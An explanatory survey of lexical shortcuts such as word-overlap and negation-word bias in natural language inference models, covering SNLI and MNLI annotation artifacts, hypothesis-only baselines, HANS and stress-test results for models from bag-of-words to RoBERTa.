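# Lexical shortcuts and word-overlap bias in natural language inference models, and the methods used to remove them

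## What is natural language inference, and what is a lexical shortcut?

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. A model receives a premise and a hypothesis and returns one of three labels: *entailment* if the hypothesis is true given the premise, *contradiction* if it is false, and *neutral* if the premise does not determine whether it is true or false. Older papers call the task recognizing textual entailment.

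Researchers use NLI mainly to test language understanding. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argue that it suits this purpose because the output is a single label, so the only hard part is representing what the sentences mean. But a model can also reach the right label with simpler rules, called lexical shortcuts, such as guessing "entailment" when the two sentences share most of their words or "contradiction" when the hypothesis contains "not". These guesses are often right, so a model that relies on them can score well on standard tests but still get very simple sentences wrong.

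### The three labels

When Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, asked people to write NLI examples, they explained the labels with one premise and three hypotheses:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Two dogs are running through a field. | There are animals outdoors. | entailment |
| Two dogs are running through a field. | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral |
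| Two dogs are running through a field. | The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction |

"Follows" has a looser meaning here than in logic. *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* repeats the standard definition from earlier work, that a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The reader can therefore use ordinary background knowledge. Entailment also has a direction. Running dogs imply animals outdoors, but not the other way around.

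Contradiction is an even looser label, and it makes sense only if both sentences describe the same scene. Otherwise, two dogs could run through a field while some other pets sit on a couch. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a boat that sank in the Pacific Ocean and a boat that sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they are about the same sinking, but the right label is neutral if they are about two. Because neutral and contradiction are hard to separate, many studies merge them into a single label, *non-entailment*, and test only whether the hypothesis follows.

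Entailment classifiers are also used to check what large language models write. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, describe a system that splits an answer into short claims and tests each claim, as the hypothesis, against passages of the source document. The benchmark *HalluScan* (2026) includes a detector that uses the same approach. If the classifier wrongly predicts "entailment", the system marks a false claim as supported by the source, and a false claim can easily consist of the source's own words rearranged.

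### SNLI and MNLI

Most of the models in this literature learned the task from two large English datasets, and people wrote the hypotheses in both.

Bowman and colleagues' Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) has 570,152 sentence pairs. Nearly all the premises are photo captions from the Flickr30k collection. About 2,500 crowd workers each saw some of these captions, without the photos, and wrote three new captions for each one: one definitely true of the photo, one possibly true, and one definitely false. The three labels are therefore about equally common, and blind guessing gets roughly a third of the pairs right. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more workers chose a label without knowing the original one. The "gold" label for these pairs is the one that at least three of the five people chose. About 2% of these pairs had no such majority, and the standard evaluation leaves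 them out.

Captions describe concrete scenes in short sentences, so SNLI has few examples of belief, possibility or time. Williams and colleagues built the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus (MNLI, or MultiNLI) to widen the range. It has 433,000 pairs, with premises from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations. The average premise is 22.3 words long, compared with 14.1 in SNLI. The collection method was almost the same as SNLI's. A worker read a line of text and wrote one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Only five of the ten genres appear in the training data. The "matched" test set covers those five, and the "mismatched" test set covers the other five so that researchers can measure how well a model performs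 on unfamiliar kinds of text.

Annotators sometimes disagree on these labels. An individual annotator's label matches the gold label 89.0% of the time in SNLI and 88.7% in MNLI. In one MNLI example, the premise is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the hypothesis is about enjoying cheese too much to give up dairy. The gold label is neutral, but one annotator chose entailment, which is also defensible.

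### The kinds of model

Neural NLI models first turn each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. They differ in what they do next, particularly in whether they keep track of word order and when they combine information from the two sentences.

**Bag-of-words models** use the words of a sentence but not their order. The simplest version, which Williams and colleagues ran as a baseline on MNLI, represents a sentence as the sum of its word embeddings. Word order doesn't change the sum, so "The actor paid the judge" and "The judge paid the actor" have the same vector, and the model cannot be trained to give them different labels.

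*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) presents a more elaborate model of this type, based on the idea that aligning the words of the two sentences is often enough. For example, one can match "Bob" with "Bob" and "cannot sleep" with "awake" to conclude "Bob is awake" from a long sentence in which Bob cannot sleep because of a thunderstorm. The model computes a soft match between every word of one sentence and the words of the other, compares each word with its match, and adds up the results. In the basic version, this sum again discards word order.

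**Recurrent sentence encoders** read a sentence word by word and update an internal state as they go, so the order of the words affects the result. The usual network for this is the LSTM (long short-term memory), often run in both directions. Conneau, Kiela and colleagues (2017), in *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data*, set out the typical arrangement. One encoder turns the premise into a vector u and the hypothesis into a vector v. The model then forms

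[u ; v ; |u − v| ; u ∗ v]

where |u − v| is the absolute difference and u ∗ v the product, both taken entry by entry. A small classifier maps this combined vector to the three labels. The premise and the hypothesis have no contact before that last stage.

**Cross-attention models** compare the premise and hypothesis word by word. The standard example is ESIM, from Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*. A bidirectional LSTM first gives each word a vector that reflects its context, aᵢ for word i of the premise and bⱼ for word j of the hypothesis. The similarity of two words is the dot product eᵢⱼ = aᵢ · bⱼ. For each premise word, the model converts these similarities into weights that sum to one and uses them to average the hypothesis vectors, so the words most similar to the premise word count most. It does the same for each hypothesis word, using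 the premise vectors. It then compares each word's vector with the corresponding average by difference and product, and a second LSTM combines the comparisons into a decision.

**BERT-type models** are pretrained on general text before they are trained on NLI. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) pretrained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, mainly by hiding 15% of the word pieces and training the network to predict them from the words on both sides. To fine-tune the model, researchers add one output layer and continue training the whole network on labeled examples, which for NLI are premise–hypothesis pairs. The two sentences are entered as a single sequence with a marker between them. Each word can attend to every other word in either sentence, so cross-attention is part of the basic design. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which came later, follow the same scheme.

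These differences affect how a model can be debiased as well as how accurate it is. A sentence encoder puts the information it extracts into one vector, which a debiasing method can act on directly, whereas in a cross-attention model most of the inference happens in the word-by-word comparison. Zhou and Bansal (2020) give this reason for using sentence encoders in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*.

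### Shortcuts, and two kinds of accuracy

A shortcut is a rule that predicts the label well on data like the training data but is not a valid way to do the task. The term comes from a broader discussion of neural networks, in which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network learns the positions and ignores the shapes. It does very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance once the shapes move to other positions.

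Relying on a shortcut is different from overfitting, in which a model fits the peculiarities of its training examples and then fails on new examples from the same source. A shortcut still works on those new examples because the regularity it depends on is present in them too. Testing on a randomly held-out part of the dataset, the usual precaution in machine learning, can therefore reveal overfitting but not a shortcut.

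We need to distinguish accuracy on data drawn in the same way as the training data (*in-distribution*, or i.i.d.) from accuracy on data where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Zhou and Bansal report the second by scoring the model only on the test examples that go against the pattern. This measure is best called hard-subset accuracy.

Overall accuracy can be about the same for a model that relies on word overlap and one that works out the meaning. Suppose that in 100 test pairs every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, and that entailment is the correct answer for 90 of them. A model that always answers "entailment" scores 90% overall but 0% on the other ten pairs. A model that works out the meaning but makes random errors on one pair in ten also scores about 90% overall, and about 90% on those ten.

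Testing a model on an unfamiliar dataset may not expose a shortcut either. MNLI's mismatched test set changes the genre of the text, but workers wrote its hypotheses under much the same instructions, and so probably with the same habits. Zhou and Bansal therefore warn that good results across several existing datasets do not show that a model is free of bias.

### Word-overlap bias and contradiction-word bias

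Word-overlap bias is a model's tendency to predict entailment because the hypothesis shares its words with the premise. Zhou and Bansal give an example from MNLI in which the premise begins "This is especially true on Menocra" and then mentions the cold winter winds there. The hypothesis only moves the opening words to the end. The label is entailment, so a model that only counts shared words will get it right.

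The same model will fail on a pair from McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*:

- Premise: The actor was paid by the judge.
- Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

Every word of the hypothesis is in the premise, but in the premise the judge paid the actor, so the correct label is non-entailment. Whether it is neutral or contradiction is debatable. The actor might have paid the judge on another occasion, which suggests neutral, but a reader would normally take the premise to imply that this did not happen. McCoy and colleagues used only two labels in HANS, their test set of such pairs, because this uncertainty came up so often.

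Contradiction-word bias is the tendency to predict contradiction because the hypothesis contains a word such as "not", "no" or "never". In Zhou and Bansal's example, the premise is "A recorded menu will provide information on how to obtain these lists", the hypothesis says that recorded menus "do not provide any information at this time", and the correct label is contradiction. But a hypothesis containing "not" can also be entailed by its premise, as when "The shop is closed on Sundays" entails "The shop is not open on Sundays". It can also be neutral. In one MNLI example, the premise is about 8 million in relief for emergency housing, the hypothesis says the money "was still not enough to solve the problem", and the gold label is neutral. Zhou and Bansal list five contradiction words, "not", "no", "never", "any" and "anything", and the last two are not negations.

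Models also tend to predict non-entailment when the two sentences have few or no words in common, which Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022) call *reverse word-overlap bias* in *Looking at the Overlooked*. That prediction would be wrong for "A couple sits in the grass" and "People are outside", because the first sentence entails the second although they share no words.

Some authors use "bias" to mean a pattern in the dataset, and others use it to mean a model's reliance on that pattern. A model may learn from a dataset that contains the pattern without relying on it. The pattern may also be genuine. Zhou and Bansal remark that it is natural for sentence pairs with high overlap to be mostly entailment pairs. Overlap is therefore real evidence of entailment, but a model should not treat it as decisive.

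### Two ways to measure overlap

Rajaee and colleagues define word overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise:

overlap = |h ∩ p| / |h|

Here h stands for the words of the hypothesis and p for those of the premise. Zhou and Bansal use the Jaccard measure instead. Jaccard similarity divides the number of distinct words the sentences share by the number of distinct words in the two together:

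Jaccard = |h ∩ p| / |h ∪ p|

In the actor and judge example, the hypothesis has five words, counting "the" twice, and all five are in the premise, so the overlap is 5/5 = 1.0. The two sentences share four distinct words: "the", "actor", "paid" and "judge". The premise adds "was" and "by", which makes six distinct words in all, so the Jaccard similarity is 4/6, or about 0.67.

The table sets this pair beside its correct counterpart and three pairs that Rajaee and colleagues use as illustrations.

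| Premise | Hypothesis | Overlap | Jaccard | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | 5/5 = 1.0 | 4/6 = 0.67 | non-entailment |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The judge paid the actor. | 5/5 = 1.0 | 4/6 = 0.67 | entailment |
| A little kid in blue is sledding down a snowy hill. | A little kid in blue sledding. | 6/6 = 1.0 | 6/10 = 0.60 | entailment |
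| Two men in wheelchairs are reaching in the air for a basketball. | The same sentence with "women" for "men" | 11/12 = 0.92 | 10/12 = 0.83 | non-entailment |
| A couple sits in the grass. | People are outside. | 0/3 = 0 | 0/9 = 0 | entailment |

The measures can rank pairs differently. The actor pair has a higher overlap ratio than the wheelchair pair but a lower Jaccard similarity, because extra words in the premise lower Jaccard similarity and don't affect the overlap ratio. With sentences of average SNLI length, 14.1 words for the premise and 8.3 for the hypothesis, Jaccard similarity cannot rise much above 0.59 even if the premise contains the entire hypothesis and no word repeats. A researcher who selects "high-overlap" pairs by Jaccard similarity will therefore tend to collect near-copies of similar length, while one who uses the overlap ratio will also find short hypotheses taken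 from long premises.

Unlike Jaccard similarity, overlap also depends on the direction of comparison. Swapping the two actor sentences lowers the overlap to 5/7, because "was" and "by" now have no match, but leaves the Jaccard similarity at 4/6. Neither measure accounts for word order, which is why the first two rows of the table have identical scores but opposite labels.

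## Why do entailment classifiers learn these shortcuts?

Classifiers learn these shortcuts mainly because the shortcuts give the right label on most of the training data. The people who wrote the hypotheses in SNLI and MNLI had habits that tied the wording of a hypothesis to its label. A network trained only to predict labels will learn any such regularity, even one that has nothing to do with inference.

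### The habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, call these regularities annotation artifacts and suggest that they come from the writing task itself. Crowd workers who have to write a true, a possible and a false sentence for each of many captions will look for quick ways to do it. For the true sentence, they can replace a specific word with a general one ("dog" with "animal", "guitar" with "instrument") or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For the possible sentence, they can add a purpose, a cause or an adjective such as "tall". For the false sentence, they can use a negation or say that the person is sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" is also a sign of contradiction in SNLI, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

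The instructions given to SNLI's crowdworkers may have encouraged some of these word patterns. In the instructions' example about two dogs, the entailed hypothesis contains "animals" and "outdoors", and the neutral one adds "to catch a stick". "Animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment in the finished dataset.

To find such words, Gururangan and colleagues scored every word against every label by pointwise mutual information (PMI):

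PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) · p(label) ) ]

The score is zero if the word occurs with the label as often as expected by chance, and it rises as the word is more concentrated in that label. With three equally common labels and natural logarithms, the maximum is log 3, or about 1.10. But a word that occurs only three times, always in contradictions, would reach this maximum by luck, so Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to every count. The rare word then has counts of 103, 100 and 100 for the three labels, and its score drops to about 0.02. A word that occurs 2,000 times, always in contradictions, would still score about 1.01.

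Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used a simpler measure, the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label:

p(label | word) = count(word, label) / count(word)

They left out words that occur fewer than five times. These are some of the "give-away" words they found in SNLI:

| Label | Word and share of its occurrences with that label |
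|---|---|
| entailment | instrument 0.90, least 0.90, touching 0.83 |
| neutral | tall 0.93, competition 0.88, because 0.83 |
| contradiction | nobody 1.00, asleep 0.91, sleeping 0.88, no 0.84 |

Three of their top ten words for contradiction are about sleeping, and another four ("nobody", "no", "alone" and "empty") work as negations.

Very common words cause the opposite problem from rare ones. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) ranked two-word phrases in SNLI by local mutual information, which multiplies a phrase's association with a label by its frequency. The top phrase for contradiction was "in the", although only 42% of its occurrences are in contradictions. Using the logarithm of the frequency instead moved "nobody is" to the top. That phrase occurs 1,784 times in the training data, always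 in contradictions.

Sentence length is also a cue. Gururangan and colleagues found that SNLI's neutral hypotheses have a median length of 9 words, while 60% of the entailed ones have 7 or fewer.

### Guessing the label without the premise

No single word helps a classifier much. Of the five words most strongly associated with contradiction in MNLI, even the most frequent occurs in only 7.6% of the contradictions. To measure how much all the cues help together, researchers train a hypothesis-only baseline, which is a classifier that is given the hypothesis without the premise. Its predictions therefore cannot be based on whether one sentence follows from the other.

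Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that treats a text as a bag of words and two-word phrases. Poliak and colleagues took the LSTM encoder of Conneau and colleagues and removed the premise. The results were close:

| Classifier | SNLI | MNLI matched | MNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the commonest label | 34.3% | 35.4% | 35.2% |
| fastText, hypothesis only | 67.0% | 53.9% | 52.3% |
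| LSTM encoder, hypothesis only | 69.0% | 55.5% | 55.2% |

A bag of words and phrases does nearly as well here as an LSTM, which reads the words in order, so most of the usable signal seems to be in the choice of words. (The LSTM figures for MNLI are for its development set.) Pretraining makes little difference. Román Jaimes trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact pretrained model, on SNLI and got 61.6% from the hypothesis alone, against 89.4% from both sentences.

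These shortcuts depend a good deal on how a dataset's hypotheses were produced. Poliak and colleagues tested a hypothesis-only baseline on ten datasets, and it beat always guessing the most common label on six. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MNLI, the only two in which people wrote hypotheses to fit a label. The baseline did no better than that guess on the other four, including SICK, where rules generated the sentences and people only labeled them.

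However, a gain over the most common label doesn't always indicate a flaw in the data. On one dataset with hypotheses of the form "X was sentient", the baseline scored 86.6%, while always guessing the most common label scored 65.4%. The baseline had learned, for instance, that experts are sentient and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues point out that this is real knowledge about the world, even if it makes the premise unnecessary.

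A high hypothesis-only score also doesn't show whether a model that sees both sentences uses the same cues. Gururangan and colleagues tested this by splitting each test set into "easy" examples, which fastText classified correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" ones, which it got wrong. ESIM, trained on both sentences, scored 92.6% on SNLI's easy examples and 71.3% on the hard ones. The gap was wider on matched MNLI, at 86.2% against 59.3%. They concluded that such models rely heavily on these cues. But ESIM's score on the hard SNLI examples is still about twice chance, even though the hypothesis cues there point to the wrong label, so it must also have drawn heavily on the premise.

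Srikanth and Rudinger tested whether full models ignore the premise in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022). They took examples that a hypothesis-only model labels correctly and edited the premise so that the correct label changed. A full model that used only the hypothesis would keep predicting the old label, but full models mostly used the new premise. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends the test to more tasks and datasets, and finds that full models may still rely on the hypothesis alone, depending on the task and the data. The hypothesis-only score is therefore best read as a measure of how strong the shortcut in a dataset is, and a separate test is needed to find out how much a particular model relies on it.

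### Why word overlap pays

Word-overlap bias involves the relation between the two sentences, so cues in the hypothesis alone cannot explain it, but its origin is similar. A quick way to write a sentence that must be true is to delete words from the premise, and Gururangan and colleagues found signs of this in SNLI. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory ones. Since the three labels are about equally common, a hypothesis with full overlap is an entailment about 96% of the time.

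McCoy and colleagues counted the cases in MNLI's training data that correspond to the overlap rule and to two narrower versions of it. Each row of the table includes the cases in the row below it.

| Rule: predict entailment if the hypothesis is ... | Examples for | Examples against | Rule is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| made up entirely of words from the premise | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
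| a complete unit in the premise's parse tree | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

A model could improve on 89% by learning what the sentences mean, but training does little to push it that way. Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, which for each example is −log of the probability the network gave to the correct label. If we count only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, a model that used only the overall label frequencies would give entailment a probability of 1/3, for an average loss of about 1.02 on the 2,419 pairs in the first row. With the overlap rule, it would give entailment a probability of 0.89 on every one of these pairs, and its average loss would fall to 0.34.

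Perfect understanding would reduce that 0.34 loss to zero. But these pairs are only 0.6% of MNLI's 392,702 training examples, so the average loss over the whole training set would fall by just 0.002. Getting all 261 exceptions right would raise accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Applying the overlap rule to these pairs also reduces the average loss only slightly, by about 0.004. However, the model has to learn almost nothing extra to use the rule, because partial overlap is evidence of entailment in the rest of the data as well.

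Many of the exceptions are also weak evidence against the overlap rule, because a second shortcut handles 133 of the 261. In those pairs, the premise contains a negation and the hypothesis doesn't, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can get them right by predicting contradiction whenever a negation disappears. This leaves 128 exceptions. If the second rule doesn't mislabel any entailments, the overlap rule is right about 94% of the time on the remaining pairs. A model can use both rules without considering who did what to whom, and few of the examples require it to. In one that does, the premise is that a subcategory of accuracy is consistency, and the hypothesis is "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency".

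The 89% figure is rough because the count seems to depend on the method. Rajaee and colleagues list 782 non-entailments with full overlap in a subset of about 66,000 MNLI pairs, three times as many as McCoy and colleagues found in the entire training set. McCoy and colleagues suspect that any dataset collected in this way would have the same imbalance, because MNLI has few exceptions even though it draws on many genres.

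The network's architecture may matter as well as the training data, since different networks can learn different things from the same examples. A bag-of-words model cannot learn to use word order, whatever data it is trained on. McCoy and colleagues also tested SPINN, a network that builds a sentence's vector phrase by phrase, following its parse tree. Trained on the same MNLI data, SPINN did better than ESIM on the pairs that test the two narrower rules, so MNLI must contain at least some evidence against those rules.

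BERT's results suggest that the shortcuts come from the training data. Earlier work had shown that BERT is good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet after training on MNLI, it got 0% on pairs where the second sentence only swaps the subject and object of the first. McCoy and colleagues think that BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge but didn't learn from MNLI how it bears on inference.

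Unfamiliar sentences may account for part of such failures. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) compares HANS with MNLI development examples in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words occur in the premise. Models trained on MNLI correctly classified 93.6% of the non-entailments in the MNLI examples and 56.2% of those in HANS. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences that begin with "Probably", and a model may fail on those because it saw few of them in training. The models did handle most of the high-overlap pairs that resemble their training data, which suggests that the rule they learned is narrower than "many shared words mean entailment".

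### Does the bias come from pretraining or from fine-tuning?

BERT could have picked up the bias in pretraining, so Rajaee and colleagues tested it on HANS before any NLI training. They placed the premise and the hypothesis on either side of a blank and compared the probabilities that BERT gave to "yes" (entailment), "maybe" (neutral) and "no" (contradiction) as the missing word. They then fine-tuned the model on small samples of NLI examples and tested it again. In a second version of the experiment, they balanced the samples across four levels of word overlap, from none to full.

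| Examples per label | MNLI | HANS entailment | HANS non-entailment | Balanced: HANS entailment | Balanced: HANS non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.0% | 57.5% | 53.1% | – | – |
| 16 | 45.6% | 73.2% | 34.4% | 95.6% | 9.3% |
| 32 | 46.9% | 98.3% | 3.3% | 82.2% | 21.5% |
| 64 | 49.6% | 99.4% | 1.1% | 69.8% | 35.1% |
| 128 | 52.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% | 95.7% | 7.7% |
| 256 | 56.4% | 98.1% | 3.3% | 84.9% | 17.5% |
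| 512 | 61.4% | 100% | 0.1% | 86.8% | 15.8% |

Without NLI training, BERT does about equally well on the entailment and non-entailment halves of HANS. After training on 32 examples per label, it answers "entailment" to nearly everything, though its accuracy on MNLI has risen by only five points. It therefore learns the shortcut well before it performs well on MNLI.

A sample of 96 random examples is very unlikely to have taught the model the rule directly. McCoy and colleagues' counts imply that pairs with full overlap make up 0.6% of MNLI, so a sample of that size would contain fewer than one of them on average. More likely, the model learns that entailed hypotheses tend to share more words with their premises and extends this trend to full overlap, the extreme case that HANS tests.

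The zero-shot result is weaker evidence than it looks, because BERT could barely do the task at that point. It scored 55.3% overall on HANS, where guessing gives 50%, and a model that guesses shows no bias either. An earlier experiment, whose design Rajaee and colleagues followed, is more convincing because it used a stronger model. Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021), in *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, prompted RoBERTa-large in the same way and got 62.6% on HANS with no NLI training. Fine-tuning on 512 MNLI examples per label raised its MNLI accuracy from 51.1% to 84.3% but lowered its HANS accuracy to 54.8%. The fine-tuned model got fewer than 10% of the non-entailments right on the HANS pairs that test the plain overlap rule.

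Utama and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning destroys something useful the model learned in pretraining. As evidence, they show that HANS accuracy after fine-tuning rose from 54.8% to 60.2% when they added a loss penalty that grows as the weights move away from their pretrained values. MNLI accuracy fell by less than two points. Training for more or fewer passes over the same examples made little difference, so the number of examples seems to matter more than the number of training steps.

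Balancing the sample by overlap helped BERT only partly and inconsistently. With 16 examples per label, accuracy on HANS non-entailments was lower than without balancing. It reached 35.1% with 64 examples per label but fell to 7.7% with 128. With 256, it averaged 17.5% with a standard deviation of 21.5 points over three random seeds, so accuracy seems to depend heavily on which examples are sampled. Far more data helps somewhat, but BERT fine-tuned on all of MNLI in the ordinary way still scored only 29.3% on the non-entailments, well below chance.

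### Newer datasets still carry the cues

Many recent datasets use text written by language models instead of crowd workers, and this text also contains words that give away the label. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that hypothesis-only classifiers limited to between 1 and 50 selected words did much better on hypotheses written by language models than on SNLI's. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) adds that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on one model's sentences also works well on those of other models, which suggests that the models produce similar patterns. One word that signaled entailment was the capitalized "There", which the models may have copied from the examples in their prompts, much as SNLI's workers seem to have picked up "animals" and "outdoors".

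Dataset builders now try to prevent these problems. In *SEA-NLI*, Chomphooyod, Ngui and colleagues (2026) present a test set of 2,160 pairs about Southeast Asian culture, written by GPT-5.2 and checked by native speakers. They instructed GPT-5.2 not to write entailed hypotheses that overlapped heavily with their premises, or contradictions that simply added "not". They then ran a bag-of-words model and DeBERTa on every pair and kept only the pairs that both got wrong. In the first round, 2% of 23,712 pairs survived. They had GPT-5.2 rewrite others under stricter instructions, and the rewritten pairs that passed form the "hard" split.

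Entailed hypotheses still overlap most with their premises, with an average Jaccard similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.34 for contradictions and 0.30 for neutral pairs. Chomphooyod and colleagues tested how well overlap alone predicts the label, using a rule that assigns entailment to the highest overlap, contradiction to the middle range and neutral to the lowest. They report a weighted F1 (precision and recall combined for each label, then averaged by label frequency) of 56.95% before filtering, 54.09% on the normal split and 39.66% on the hard one.

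On the hard split, then, overlap is little better than guessing, but hypothesis length is a more useful cue than on the normal split. A similar rule that predicts entailment for the longest hypotheses scored 39.02% on the normal split and 54.04% on the hard one, which Chomphooyod and colleagues attribute to the hard split's larger share of entailments. They also gave two language models the hypotheses without the premises, and the models scored between 21% and 29%, below chance. This is a weaker check than the ones on SNLI and MNLI, where the classifier first trained on thousands of hypotheses from the same dataset and could learn its particular cues.

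## Which tests expose the shortcuts, and what does each measure?

Researchers test for a shortcut by scoring a model on pairs where the shortcut gives the wrong label. *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018) made such pairs by adding phrases to existing MNLI examples. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) changed single words in SNLI sentences. McCoy and colleagues generated HANS from templates, and Zhou and Bansal selected their pairs from MNLI.

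Some of these tests check for word-overlap bias and others for reverse word-overlap bias, so they catch different errors.

| Test | Source of the pairs | Hard cases | Error it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap stress test (Naik and colleagues) | MNLI, with "and true is true" added to the hypothesis | entailments | rejecting a hypothesis because it has new words |
| Negation stress test (Naik and colleagues) | MNLI, with "and false is not true" added to the hypothesis | entailment and neutral pairs | predicting contradiction because of "not" |
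| HANS (McCoy and colleagues) | templates | non-entailments | accepting a hypothesis because the premise contains all its words |
| Balanced overlap set (Zhou and Bansal) | MNLI pairs with high overlap | non-entailments | accepting a hypothesis because overlap is high |
| Balanced contradiction-word set (Zhou and Bansal) | MNLI pairs with a word such as "no" in the hypothesis | entailment and neutral pairs | predicting contradiction because of that word |
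| One-word substitution (Glockner and colleagues) | SNLI premises with one word changed | contradictions | accepting a hypothesis because all but one of its words match |

### Adding a phrase that changes nothing

Naik and colleagues began with a sample of MNLI examples that the best sentence encoder of the time got wrong, and sorted them by apparent cause. Word overlap accounted for 29% of the errors and negation for 13%, while 26% had no obvious cause.

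They then built tests for the main causes with a mechanical edit. The edit relies on a fact of logic: joining a sentence to a statement that is always true doesn't change the conditions under which the sentence is true. A premise that entails "The country's history has been turbulent" also entails "The country's history has been turbulent and true is true". The same goes for contradiction and neutral, so every edited pair keeps its old label and nobody has to label it again. Three of the tests work this way:

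- The word-overlap test adds "and true is true" to the end of every hypothesis in the MNLI development set.
- The negation test adds "and false is not true" instead.
- The length-mismatch test leaves the hypothesis alone and adds "and true is true" to the premise five times.

Naik and colleagues ran six sentence encoders on these tests. Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, later ran the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained model of the same general type. These are the accuracies on the matched genres:

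| Model | MNLI, unedited | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 63.5% | 53.6% | 43.7% | 48.0% |
| Plain BiLSTM | 70.2% | 57.0% | 51.4% | 49.7% |
| InferSent (Conneau and colleagues' encoder) | 70.3% | 50.0% | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| BiLSTM with inner attention | 71.3% | 53.7% | 49.5% | 48.6% |
| Stacked BiLSTM with gated attention | 73.7% | 58.3% | 52.4% | 63.7% |
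| Stacked BiLSTM with shortcut connections | 74.2% | 47.2% | 39.5% | 48.2% |
| BERT | 86.0% | 61.2% | 57.3% | 83.7% |
| XLNet | 89.2% | 71.0% | 60.0% | 87.2% |
| RoBERTa | 90.0% | 64.3% | 59.0% | 87.5% |

Every model loses accuracy on every test. Among the first six models, the encoder that scores highest on the unedited data falls below the bag-of-words model on both tests that edit the hypothesis. Padding the premise lowers the three pretrained models' accuracy only slightly, but adding a single phrase to the hypothesis lowers it by 18 to 31 points.

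The odd wording of the edited sentences doesn't seem to mislead people much, at least on two of the tests. Naik and colleagues had three annotators label samples, and the annotators' labels agreed with the original ones 91% of the time on the word-overlap test and 85% on the length-mismatch test, close to the 88.7% for individual annotators on ordinary MNLI pairs. They give no figure for the negation test.

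The word-overlap test has a misleading name, because it lowers overlap. In the example above, the premise is "Possibly no other country has had such a turbulent history". Three of the hypothesis's six words ("history", "has" and "turbulent") occur in it, so overlap is 0.5. The added phrase has four words, none of them in the premise, and lowers overlap to 0.3. The test therefore catches wrongly rejected entailments, the opposite of the error HANS catches. The models' mistakes mostly fit this reading. Of InferSent's errors, 35% were pairs it wrongly called neutral on unedited data, compared with 86% on the word-overlap test.

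Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) mix up the two errors in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, where they describe the word-overlap test as exploiting models' sensitivity to high overlap. That description better fits another test in the same suite, which replaces one word of a sentence with its antonym, as in "I love the Cinderella story" and "I hate the Cinderella story". The two sentences share most of their words, but the correct label is contradiction. The six encoders scored between 6% and 36% on this test, and most of their errors were false entailments.

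The negation test also seems to measure the effect of extra words more than the effect of negation, as Naik and colleagues concluded. If "not" pushed models toward contradiction, the models should wrongly predict contradiction more often than on the unedited data. Naik and colleagues found no such increase, but the models again wrongly labeled more pairs neutral. The scores in the table also support their conclusion. The negation phrase lowers the six encoders' scores by only 3 to 10 points more than "and true is true" does, and its extra word could account for part of that difference.

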